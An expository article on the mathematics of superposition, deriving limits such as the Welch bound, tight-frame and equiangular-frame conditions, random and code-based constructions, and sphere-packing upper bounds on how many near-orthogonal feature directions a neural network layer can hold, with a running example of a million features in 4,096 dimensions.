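# Mathematical limits on how many near-orthogonal features a neural network can pack

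## What is being counted

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A layer with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. If the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, many more directions fit, and the network can give every property its own direction, but with some interference between properties. The limit matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, because it affects how many properties they should expect to find in a layer and how cleanly they can hope to separate them. Much of the mathematics is older than the networks and comes from frame theory, which studies sets of vectors with more members than dimensions, and compressed sensing, which recovers long lists of numbers that are mostly zeros from a few measurements.

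### Activations, overlap and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation. The whole list is a vector h, a point in a d-dimensional activation space. In a language model, each layer produces one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word).

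The basic way to compare two vectors is to take their dot product, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The dot product of two vectors of length one, here called their overlap, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

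A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may represent, such as "this text is in French". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as any function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not some network represents it. This definition is convenient for proofs, but it makes the number of features infinite, because every weighted mixture of "cat" and "car" is also a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to exclude such mixtures. They considered several definitions and leaned towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The theorems avoid this problem by taking a fixed list of m features as given and addressing only whether a layer can store them.

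### The linear model and its two claims

Nearly all the theory rests on one equation for the activation vector:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Σ zᵢaᵢ

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, and aᵢ is its feature direction. When the feature is active, the layer adds aᵢ, scaled by zᵢ, to its activations. On a French text about dogs, h would contain the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction, and nothing from the features whose value is zero. An input is k-sparse if at most k features are active on it.

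The idea that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that earlier writers had often merged. Linear representation is the claim, expressed by the equation above, that the layer adds features together as directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature can be recovered by a dot product with its own fixed direction. Formally, every feature i has a readout direction rᵢ such that rᵢ · h differs from zᵢ by less than a tolerance ε on every input under consideration.

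The second claim matters because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product with h, so it can read a linearly accessible feature in one step. Elhage and colleagues listed this accessibility as a benefit of linear representations. Garg and colleagues showed that it is an additional requirement, and that a layer needs more dimensions to satisfy both claims than to satisfy the first alone.

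Evidence on how much of a real network obeys either claim is mixed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also describe a network trained on games of Othello, where linear readouts reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones but 99% at telling "my stone" from "your stone". The researchers had first guessed the wrong feature. The survey also cites evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network encodes the position of a token in concentric rings. The bounds on capacity therefore apply only to the part of a layer's content that takes the form of directions. They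 also don't show which features the network uses, since, as Lee and colleagues stress, a readout can recover a feature that the rest of the network doesn't use.

The things to count are directions, not neurons. Interpretability researchers became interested in superposition because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a simple example in which two features start on separate neurons and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

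### Signal and interference

Suppose the linear model holds and a readout takes the dot product of rᵢ with h. Substituting the sum for h gives

rᵢ · h = zᵢ(rᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(rᵢ · aⱼ)

where the sum on the right runs over every feature j other than i. The first term is the signal. If rᵢ · aᵢ = 1, it equals the value the readout is after. The sum is the interference, the error that other active features cause. Feature j contributes to it only when zⱼ is not zero, and then in proportion to the dot product between its own direction and the readout direction for i. The simplest choice is a tied readout, which uses the feature directions themselves (rᵢ = aᵢ), though a layer may do better with readout directions that differ from them.

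With unit-length directions and a tied readout, each active feature contributes its value times its overlap with the direction being read. Suppose a text is not in French, and 20 other features are active with value 1, each with an overlap of 0.05 in size with the "French" direction. If all the overlaps are positive, the contributions add up to 1, and the readout is the same as for a French text with no interference. If half are positive and half are negative, the contributions cancel and the readout is exactly right. The error therefore depends on how many features are active together and whether their contributions add up or cancel, as well as on the size of the pairwise overlaps.

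Cross terms can even help reconstruction when features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text. The networks often gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". Treating every overlap as harmful would therefore overstate the error that superposition causes on data like these. Most of the theorems still don't use these correlations, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover inputs where "Christmas" appears without "December".

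### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example has m = 3 features in d = 2 dimensions. Place three unit-length directions at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Every pair has an overlap of −1/2. We assume feature values are zero or positive, and we read each feature with a tied readout followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

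If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving t, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values. The same works for the other two features, so a plane can represent three features exactly as long as only one is active at a time.

Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. The dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which clipping changes to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The readout picks out the right pair but halves both values. If all three features are active with value 1, their directions sum to zero, so h is the same vector as when no features are active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

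The two failures differ in kind. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3 red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red with 2/3 each of green and blue) land on the same point of the plane. But if colours that mix all three are excluded, every point corresponds to exactly one colour. So if at most two features can be active, h determines their values, and a decoder that uses this limit can recover them in full. Clipped dot products do not use it, so they do not recover the values in full. Even in two dimensions, then, whether three features "fit" depends on which combinations can occur and how the features are decoded.

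### The toy autoencoder and its successors

The current discussion goes back to the 2022 experiments of Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about the underlying idea, and neuroscientists had long studied codes that spread one concept over many cells. Elhage and colleagues did not claim the idea as new, but they built a network small enough to show it happening.

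An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. In the toy version the input is a list x of m synthetic feature values. Each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and m columns compresses the list to h = Wx, which is the linear model again, with the columns of W as feature directions. To rebuild the list, the network takes the dot product of h with every column, adds a constant bias b to each result, and clips:

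x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the experimenters labelled important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, it kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

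The ReLU lets the network store more features than it has dimensions. For a version without it, Elhage and colleagues wrote the loss as the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the network represents more features and one that grows with the squared overlaps between them. In that linear version, once the dimensions run out, the second term always outweighs the first, so storing an extra feature never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when a single feature is active, because the resulting negative output is set to zero. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. The rarer the features, the larger the share of non-empty inputs that have only one active feature, and the less error the network incurs by sharing dimensions. This is the same effect as in the 120-degree example, except that here the network learned the arrangement through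 training. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

The experimenter chooses the features in the toy network, but nobody knows a trained language model's features in advance. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, its dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many dictionary entries, or latents, at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained for several sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

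### Four different counts

The example used from here on is a layer with d = 4,096 dimensions and a list of m = 1,000,000 features, or about 244 features per dimension. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on the 4,096-dimensional layers of a Llama model, so the example's width is realistic, and its feature count is about thirty times the number of latents in those autoencoders.

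Whether the million features fit in this layer depends on what "capacity" means. Writers on the subject use the word for several quantities (Shi and colleagues distinguish seven), and at least four of these quantities lead to different answers.

The most generous count is the number of unit vectors that fit in a space when no two may overlap by more than some limit μ. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the answer is 4,096 when μ is zero. For any fixed μ above zero, the count grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This count does not require that features can be read back from their sum, and good spacing does not guarantee that they can. For example, three unit vectors in a plane are spaced as widely as possible when they are 120 degrees apart, but they then sum to zero, so activating all three equally gives the same result as activating none.

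Counting the feature values that a decoder can recover is more demanding and requires specifying the decoder, the inputs and the tolerance ε. The inputs matter mainly through k, the number of features active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if the decoder uses fixed dot products and must work for every k-sparse input, the required width grows roughly with the square of k. The nonlinear decoders of compressed sensing need a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

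A count of messages is the number of inputs that produce distinguishable activation vectors. Each message is a whole pattern of feature values, so there are far more possible messages than features. If exactly two features out of a million are active, there are about 500 billion possible pairs. The count is limited by how finely the hardware can resolve each activation. The number of dimensions alone sets no limit, because a single real number of unlimited precision could encode any message. Even when two vectors differ measurably, there may be no practical way for the next layer to recover which features produced them.

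Finally, a network has to compute new features from the ones it has. From "in French" and "about dogs", a layer might compute "in French and about dogs" for later layers to use, along with many other combinations, and its weights have to specify all of them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for broad families of such logical tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, while the number they can store may grow exponentially with n. A layer could therefore be wide enough to store the million features of the example but too narrow to compute them.

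## The smallest overlap that a given number of directions can have

When a layer has more features than dimensions, some of the feature directions must overlap. The minimum overlap depends only on the number of features, m, and the number of dimensions, d, and a few lines of linear algebra are enough to find it. The calculation uses only m unit vectors in a d-dimensional space, without a decoder or inputs.

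### From the Gram matrix to the Welch bound

The overlaps of all pairs form a table with m rows and m columns, called the Gram matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢ · aⱼ. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a unit vector with itself, which is 1, so the trace (the sum of the diagonal) is m. The rank of G is at most d because the vectors are d-dimensional, and a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues. So G has at most d positive eigenvalues, and they add up to the trace, m.

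For a symmetric matrix, the squares of all the entries add up to the same number as the squares of the eigenvalues. If d numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and here that means m/d each. Therefore

Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)² ≥ d × (m/d)² = m²/d

where the sum runs over all i and j. The diagonal accounts for m of this. Removing it leaves a floor on the total squared overlap between different directions:

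Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ)² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d, for i ≠ j

The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. For three directions in a plane, the lower bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Three directions 120 degrees apart have six off-diagonal entries of −1/2, whose squares add up to 1.5, so no other arrangement has less total squared overlap.

There are m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries, so their average square is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest can't be smaller than the average, which gives

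μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974. The same calculation without its last step gives an equal lower bound on the root-mean-square overlap, a version that *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) singles out as especially useful. The difference between this average and the overlap of the worst pair matters a great deal below.

### Tight frames and equiangular tight frames

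The total squared overlap reaches its lower bound when all d eigenvalues equal m/d. The vectors then cover every dimension evenly, meaning that for any unit vector u, the squares of its m dot products with them add up to m/d. Such a set is called a tight frame. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem which implies that a tight frame of m unit vectors exists whenever m is at least d, so the lower bound on average squared overlap can be reached for every such m.

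Tightness alone does not keep the largest overlap between two directions small. For example, 244 copies of the 4,096 coordinate axes form a tight frame of 999,424 directions. This frame has the least possible total squared overlap, but each direction has 243 exact duplicates that no readout could distinguish from it.

A tight frame meets the Welch bound only if every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap, which makes it an equiangular tight frame. The three directions at 120 degrees form one, as do six directions in three dimensions, one along each line through opposite corners of an icosahedron. In the icosahedron example, every pair has an absolute overlap of 1/√5.

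Activations are real vectors, and in d-dimensional real space at most d(d + 1)/2 lines can make equal angles with one another. The proof represents each line by the d × d matrix aaᵀ, where a is a unit vector along the line. The entry-by-entry dot product of two such matrices is the square of the overlap between the two directions. If this square is the same number below 1 for every pair of lines, the matrices are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than d(d + 1)/2, the dimension of the space of symmetric d × d matrices. Sets of 3, 6 and 28 lines reach this limit in two, three and seven dimensions. In four dimensions the limit is 10, but the maximum is 6.

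For d = 4,096 the limit is 8,390,656, so a million directions pass this test, but they fail a stricter one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who use equiangular frames to work out how many features a layer can read at once, cite a rule from the 1970s that 1/μ must be an odd integer in a real equiangular tight frame unless m is d + 1 or 2d. With d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the Welch bound gives 1/μ ≈ 64.13, so no such frame exists. In 4,096 dimensions 1/μ always exceeds 64, so its smallest possible odd value is 65, which gives m ≈ 134,120.2. A real equiangular tight frame in this layer therefore has at most 134,120 directions, far fewer than the general limit.

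Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a frame exists. Constructions usually come from combinatorial objects such as strongly regular graphs, and for many pairs of d and m nobody has found a frame or ruled one out. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) catalogues the cases, with a separate table for real frames. This matters less for a network, because training doesn't have to meet the bound exactly.

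### A million directions in 4,096 dimensions

For the running example, the total squared overlap is at least

1,000,000 × 995,904 / 4,096 ≈ 243 million

Dividing this total by the number of ordered pairs, almost a trillion, gives an average squared overlap of 0.000243. The Welch bound is the square root of that average, about 0.01559. It concerns only the directions and involves no assumptions about a decoder, inputs or tolerance for errors.

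As m grows, the bound rises towards 1/√d, which is 1/64 = 0.015625. With a million directions, it is within about 0.2% of that ceiling. The bound also limits how many directions can have overlaps no larger than μ. This limit rises steeply as μ approaches 1/√d, from about 6,900 directions at μ = 0.01 to about 52,000 at 0.015 and 1.28 million at 0.0156. When μ is 1/√d or larger, the bound places no limit on how many features fit.

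Past d(d + 1)/2 directions, the Welch bound can't be exact, and a 1955 result by R. A. Rankin on packing caps on a sphere gives a slightly higher lower bound. Subtracting 1/d from each diagonal entry of the matrices aaᵀ puts them in a space of d(d + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions, where the dot product of any two is (a · b)² − 1/d. Rankin's result implies that a space of D dimensions has room for at most D + 1 vectors that are all more than 90 degrees apart. With more than d(d + 1)/2 directions, then, at least one of these dot products is zero or positive, and the corresponding pair of directions has an overlap of at least 1/√d.

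The smallest possible overlap can be higher than both of these lower bounds. For five directions in a plane, the Welch bound is 0.61 and Rankin's is 0.71. But five lines through a point divide 180 degrees into five angles, so some pair is at most 36 degrees apart and has an overlap of at least 0.81.

The higher-order Welch bounds repeat the trace-and-rank argument after raising every entry of the Gram matrix to a power t. The diagonal stays at 1, while the rank can grow, though only up to the binomial coefficient C(d + t − 1, t), as *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) explains. The result is

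μ²ᵗ ≥ (1/(m − 1)) × (m/C(d + t − 1, t) − 1)

For t = 2 and d = 4,096, the right-hand side is negative until m passes 8.4 million, and the bound exceeds Rankin's only above about 16.8 million. It never rises above 0.0186, however many directions there are. For t = 3, the bound gives no information below about 11.5 billion directions. At one million directions, the original Welch bound is the strongest of these bounds.

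The same calculation does, however, limit the average squared overlap. If some pairs overlap less than 0.0156, others must overlap more. An overlap of 0.0156 is small for one pair, but each feature can overlap with 999,999 others. On average, the squares of a feature's overlaps with the others add up to at least 243, compared with the 1 that it contributes to its own readout.

Almost any arrangement comes close to this average. If the directions are independent and uniformly random, the expected squared overlap of a pair is exactly 1/d, so the root-mean-square overlap is about 0.2% above the floor. The largest overlap in a random set is several times higher, so careful arrangement could help mainly by reducing the overlap of the worst pairs.

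### Sharing out the dimensions

The total says nothing about which features bear the overlap. For that, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, which Scherlis and colleagues call its capacity. In the toy models the columns wᵢ of the weight matrix can have different lengths, so the definition allows for this:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, which contributes ‖wᵢ‖⁴, so a feature orthogonal to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, meaning it has a dimension to itself. For unit vectors, Dᵢ = 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with the other features. A feature the network leaves out has wᵢ = 0, and its dimensionality is 0 by convention.

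The dimensionalities of all m features add up to at most d. The proof by Scherlis and colleagues again uses the rank of the Gram matrix G. Row i of G lists the dot products of wᵢ with every column. Scaling this row to length one gives a vector uᵢ. Its i-th entry is ‖wᵢ‖² divided by the length of the original row, so the square of that entry is Dᵢ.

All the rows lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions within the m-dimensional space of feature values. The i-th entry of uᵢ is also its dot product with eᵢ, the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since uᵢ has length one and lies in the subspace, this dot product is no larger than the length of the shadow that eᵢ casts on the subspace. The squared lengths of the m shadows add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d. Hence

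D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ ≤ d

For unit vectors, this inequality implies the floor on total squared overlap. It also limits the features' combined share to the number of dimensions. In the running example, the average feature gets at most 4,096/1,000,000 of a dimension, or about 1/244. The shares need not be equal. If 2,000 features each used a full dimension, the other 998,000 would have to share the remaining 2,096, leaving each with about half the previous average.

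Scherlis and colleagues also proved that the d dimensions can be split among features in any way, as long as each feature's share is between 0 and 1 and the shares add up to d. They then found the best split for a toy model that sums the squares of its neurons' inputs. Features with enough influence on the loss receive a whole dimension, those with too little receive none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing lowers the loss only if the feature values have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher for a feature that is usually zero.

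### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of each feature in their trained toy models and found that the values clustered at a few fractions. Each fraction corresponds to a regular shape with one feature direction at each corner.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
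| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees. Every fraction equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, because the features share all the dimensions equally. In the triangle, for example, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

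Larger toy models combined these shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different subspaces didn't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions could form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle then has dimensionality 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, whereas an even split would give each feature 3/5.

Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. They are far from optimal by the standard of the Welch bound, because the overlap within a pair is −1. Yet four features arranged as two pairs in a plane have a total squared overlap of 4, the minimum for m = 4 and d = 2. All of this overlap is negative, so a ReLU removes its effect whenever only one member of a pair is active. Training therefore favours arrangements whose overlaps do little harm after the ReLU, even if the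 worst overlap is large.

Unequal features distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues placed five features in a plane, where they formed a pentagon, and made one of them active less and less often. The pentagon stretched as the other four moved toward the rare feature. Once that feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

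Correlations between features also affected their arrangement. The networks tended to make features that occur together orthogonal or, if there was no room, to place them side by side or, failing that, to merge them into one direction. Features that never occur together tended to become opposites. Training often got stuck in an inferior shape, so the experimenters had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the best result. A shape found in a trained network is therefore not necessarily optimal.

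Scherlis and colleagues later explained why the shapes come in orthogonal groups. They proved that the dimensionalities add up to exactly d only if the features fall into blocks in mutually orthogonal subspaces, with the directions in each block forming a tight frame whose vectors may differ in length. One huge block satisfies this condition as well as many small ones do, so the condition doesn't determine which arrangement is best. Their toy model always produced one large block for the features that shared dimensions, whereas the ReLU models of Elhage and colleagues produced many small ones.

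The suggested reason is a trade-off between each feature's length and its share of the dimensions. Within a block, a feature's squared length is proportional to its share. Feature lengths can be scaled independently in separate blocks, but the shares in each block must add up to a whole number. Block size matters for interpretability because, with small blocks, axes can be chosen so that each mixes only a few features.

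In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recover such blocks from the matrix WWᵀ, which does not depend on the order of the features. In their three-dimensional example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair. The matrix has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis. These eigenvalues are the numbers of features per dimension, and their reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities. Ivanov and colleagues proved that in toy models that use their whole budget, every feature lies within a single eigenspace, and they classified the possible symmetric arrangements, including all the shapes in the table. The theorem does not predict which arrangement a given loss and dataset will produce, and Prieto and colleagues' experiments on word lists showed that correlated data can favour overlaps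 between related features.

### What the overlap costs a linear readout

The error that overlap causes depends on the inputs and the readout. In the simplest case, the feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and the total error is the squared error of each estimate, averaged over inputs and summed over all m features. With a tied readout and unit-length directions, the total error equals the total squared overlap, so it is at least m(m − d)/d.

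An untied readout can have a lower total error, but Shi and colleagues show that this error is still at least m − d. The layer maps m independent feature values to d activations, so it loses at least m − d independent combinations of them. Each lost combination has variance one, and no linear readout can recover any of it.

In the running example, the total error is at least 995,904 for any linear readout and at least about 243 million for a tied one. Ignoring the activations and guessing zero for every feature gives a total error of 1,000,000. On these inputs, the best linear readout has an error only 0.4% lower than that guess, and the tied readout's error is at least 243 times as large as the guess's.

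For a tight frame, the two lower bounds differ by a factor of m/d, and the whole improvement comes from shrinking the estimates. The best readout directions are the feature directions multiplied by d/m. With a million features, this readout returns about 1/244 of an active feature's value, plus interference reduced in the same proportion, so the ratio of signal to interference doesn't change.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) requires rᵢ · aᵢ = 1 for every feature, so that each readout returns its own feature at full strength. The matrix of dot products rᵢ · aⱼ then has trace m and rank at most d, just like the Gram matrix. The sum of its squared off-diagonal entries therefore has the same floor of m(m − d)/d, even when the readout directions are chosen freely. Without the requirement, the floor seems to fail even for three directions at 120 degrees,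 because making a readout vector a tenth as long reduces the interference from 1/2 to 1/20. But it also reduces the signal from 1 to 1/10.

An untied readout helps if the directions don't form a tight frame, because it can compensate for some of the unevenness. Borobia and colleagues show that the best full-strength readouts reach the floor if and only if every feature has the same leverage, a measure of how much a direction stands out from the rest of the set. Seven sets of random directions they tested came within 0.05% of the floor, while all the trained dictionaries they measured were further above it. Being close to the floor therefore doesn't show that training has found an efficient arrangement.

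When features are sparse, these totals amount to a small error in each readout. Suppose that about 20 of the million features are active on each input, with values of 1 or −1 at random. Each feature then has a variance of 0.00002. With a tight frame, a tied readout has a mean squared error about 243 times that variance, or 0.0049, so a typical error is 0.07. This is small compared with an active value of 1, so the readout is usually enough to determine whether a feature is active. Always guessing zero still has a lower mean squared error, because that guess is right on almost every input.

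Making features rarer doesn't increase the fraction of variance that a linear readout explains, because the error falls only as fast as the variance. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, in which two features are stored as opposite directions in a single dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p, with value 1 when active. The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however small p is. A readout with a ReLU is wrong only when both features are active, and at p = 0.01 it explains about 99% of the variance.

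## How many directions fit at a chosen tolerance

The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap among a given number of directions. Claims about superposition usually concern the largest number of directions, m, that fit in d dimensions when the absolute overlap of any two is at most μ. The Welch bound limits m only when μ is below 1/√d, or 1/64 in the 4,096-dimensional layer, so bounding m at larger μ requires other arguments. This count still considers only the directions, not a decoder or inputs.

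### Drawing directions at random

We can show simply that many nearly orthogonal directions exist by drawing vectors at random and proving that they have a nonzero chance of all being nearly orthogonal to each other. Let each coordinate of each vector be 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a separate fair coin toss. Every vector then has length one, and the overlap of any two is (s₁ + … + s_d)/d, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

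The first step bounds the chance that a single pair overlaps by μ or more. For any λ > 0, the average of exp(λsᵢ) is (e^λ + e^−λ)/2, which is at most exp(λ²/2). The signs are independent, so the average of exp(λ(s₁ + … + s_d)) is at most exp(dλ²/2). Whenever the sum reaches dμ, this exponential is at least exp(λdμ), which can happen with probability at most exp(dλ²/2 − λdμ). Setting λ = μ makes that limit as small as possible, exp(−dμ²/2). Overlaps of −μ or below are just as likely, so

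P(|aᵢ · aⱼ| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

The second step covers all the pairs. There are fewer than m²/2 of them, and the chance that at least one is bad is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). This is at most 1 if

m ≤ exp(dμ²/4)

At least one set of m directions then has all its pairwise overlaps below μ. The same bound holds for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere.

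For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives μ ≈ 0.116. This slightly overestimates the largest overlap in a typical draw of that size, which is about 0.11. Both figures are about seven times the Welch bound of 0.0156.

Adding sign vectors one at a time guarantees a larger set than drawing them all at once, where one pair with too much overlap spoils the whole set. Each vector in the set rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dμ²/2) of all the candidates, so the set can grow to at least ½ exp(dμ²/2) vectors before the candidates run out. This doubles the exponent and lowers the overlap needed for a million directions to about 0.084.

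### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition often credit the exponential count to a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. The lemma guarantees that any m points in a space of any dimension can be mapped into d dimensions by a linear map that multiplies every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η, provided that d ≥ C ln m/η² for some constant C.

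To get near-orthogonal directions from it, apply the map to m mutually orthogonal unit vectors and the origin. The dot product of two vectors depends only on lengths and a distance:

a · b = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖²)/2

Before the map, the three squared lengths are 1, 1 and 2, so the dot product is zero. The map changes the first two by at most η and the third by at most 2η, so the new dot product is at most 2η in absolute value. *Waring Rank, Parameterized and Exact Algorithms* (2018) uses the lemma this way to obtain m unit vectors with small overlaps in a number of dimensions proportional to log m. The usual proof of the lemma chooses the map at random, so this method is the random construction with a different constant.

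The lemma gives only a lower bound on how many directions fit. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that some sets of m points need on the order of log m/η² dimensions, for almost every η of interest. But those sets don't consist of orthogonal vectors, so the theorem doesn't limit the number of near-orthogonal directions.

### Directions from error-correcting codes

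When the allowed overlap is small, structured sets hold far more directions than random ones. In four dimensions, for example, the four coordinate axes and the eight vectors (1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/2 form three orthonormal bases. Any two of these 12 directions that come from different bases have an absolute overlap of 1/2, which is 1/√4.

Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes from 1972, extend the pattern to every dimension d that is a power of four. They give d/2 + 1 orthonormal bases, and directions from different bases have an absolute overlap of 1/√d. Because 4,096 is 4⁶, the layer has room for 2,049 such bases, or 8,392,704 directions, with no overlap above 1/64 = 0.015625.

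Any million of these will work for the running example, so the smallest possible coherence for a million directions lies between the Welch bound, 0.01559, and 0.015625. A related family, the Delsarte–Goethals codes, provides more directions but with larger overlaps. In 4,096 dimensions, it provides 2³⁴ sign vectors, about 17 billion, with overlaps of at most 1/32.

We have no reason to expect training to find such an arrangement, but its existence means that the random construction is a poor guide to how many directions can fit at small μ.

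### Upper limits from packing points on a sphere

Coding theorists study a one-sided version of the problem, in which the dot product of any two points on a sphere must not exceed μ but can be arbitrarily negative. If m directions have absolute overlaps of at most μ, then those directions and their opposites form a one-sided arrangement of 2m points.

Rankin settled the case μ = 0 by proving that at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise dot products of zero or less. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) restates this as the orthoplex bound. The d coordinate axes and their opposites reach this limit. So if only positive overlaps count, as when a ReLU removes the negative ones, the example layer can hold 8,192 directions with no harmful overlap.

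For positive μ, the main tool is Philippe Delsarte's method, which uses a polynomial f that is zero or negative at every permitted overlap. In the sum of f(aᵢ · aⱼ) over all i and j, only the m terms with i = j can be positive, so the sum is at most m f(1). For a suitable class of polynomials, the sum is also at least m²f₀ for any arrangement of the directions, where f₀ is the average of f over the overlaps of random directions. If f₀ is positive, the two bounds together give m ≤ f(1)/f₀.

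Take f(t) = t²(t² − μ²) with μ² = 1/d. For random directions the average of t² is 1/d and the average of t⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)). The method then gives

m ≤ d(d + 2)/2

which for d = 4,096 is 8,392,704. The Kerdock directions reach this number exactly, so at μ = 1/64 the count is known.

Larger overlaps require polynomials of higher degree, and Levenshtein found good ones for each degree. *One Discrete Gaussian Sample in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (2026) uses the finite-dimensional form of his bound, which implies that at most C(d + j − 1, j) directions fit if μ is no larger than the largest zero of the degree-j Gegenbauer polynomial for d + 2 dimensions. For j = 2, that zero is 1/√(d + 2) and the limit is d(d + 1)/2, the same as for equiangular lines. At μ = 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest j that meets this condition is 16, and the limit is about 3 × 10⁴⁴.

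Kabatiansky and Levenshtein let the degree grow in proportion to d, and in 1978 obtained a formula for very high dimensions. With a = ½((1 − μ²)^(−1/2) − 1), it limits m to

2^((H(a) + o(1))d), where H(a) = (1 + a) log₂(1 + a) − a log₂ a

The o(1) term vanishes as d grows. For small μ, the main part of the upper bound is about exp((dμ²/4) ln(4e/μ²)), while adding vectors one at a time guarantees about exp(dμ²/2). The exponent in the upper bound is larger by a factor of roughly ln(1/μ) + 1.2, or 3.5 at μ = 0.1. This remaining gap grows slowly as μ shrinks.

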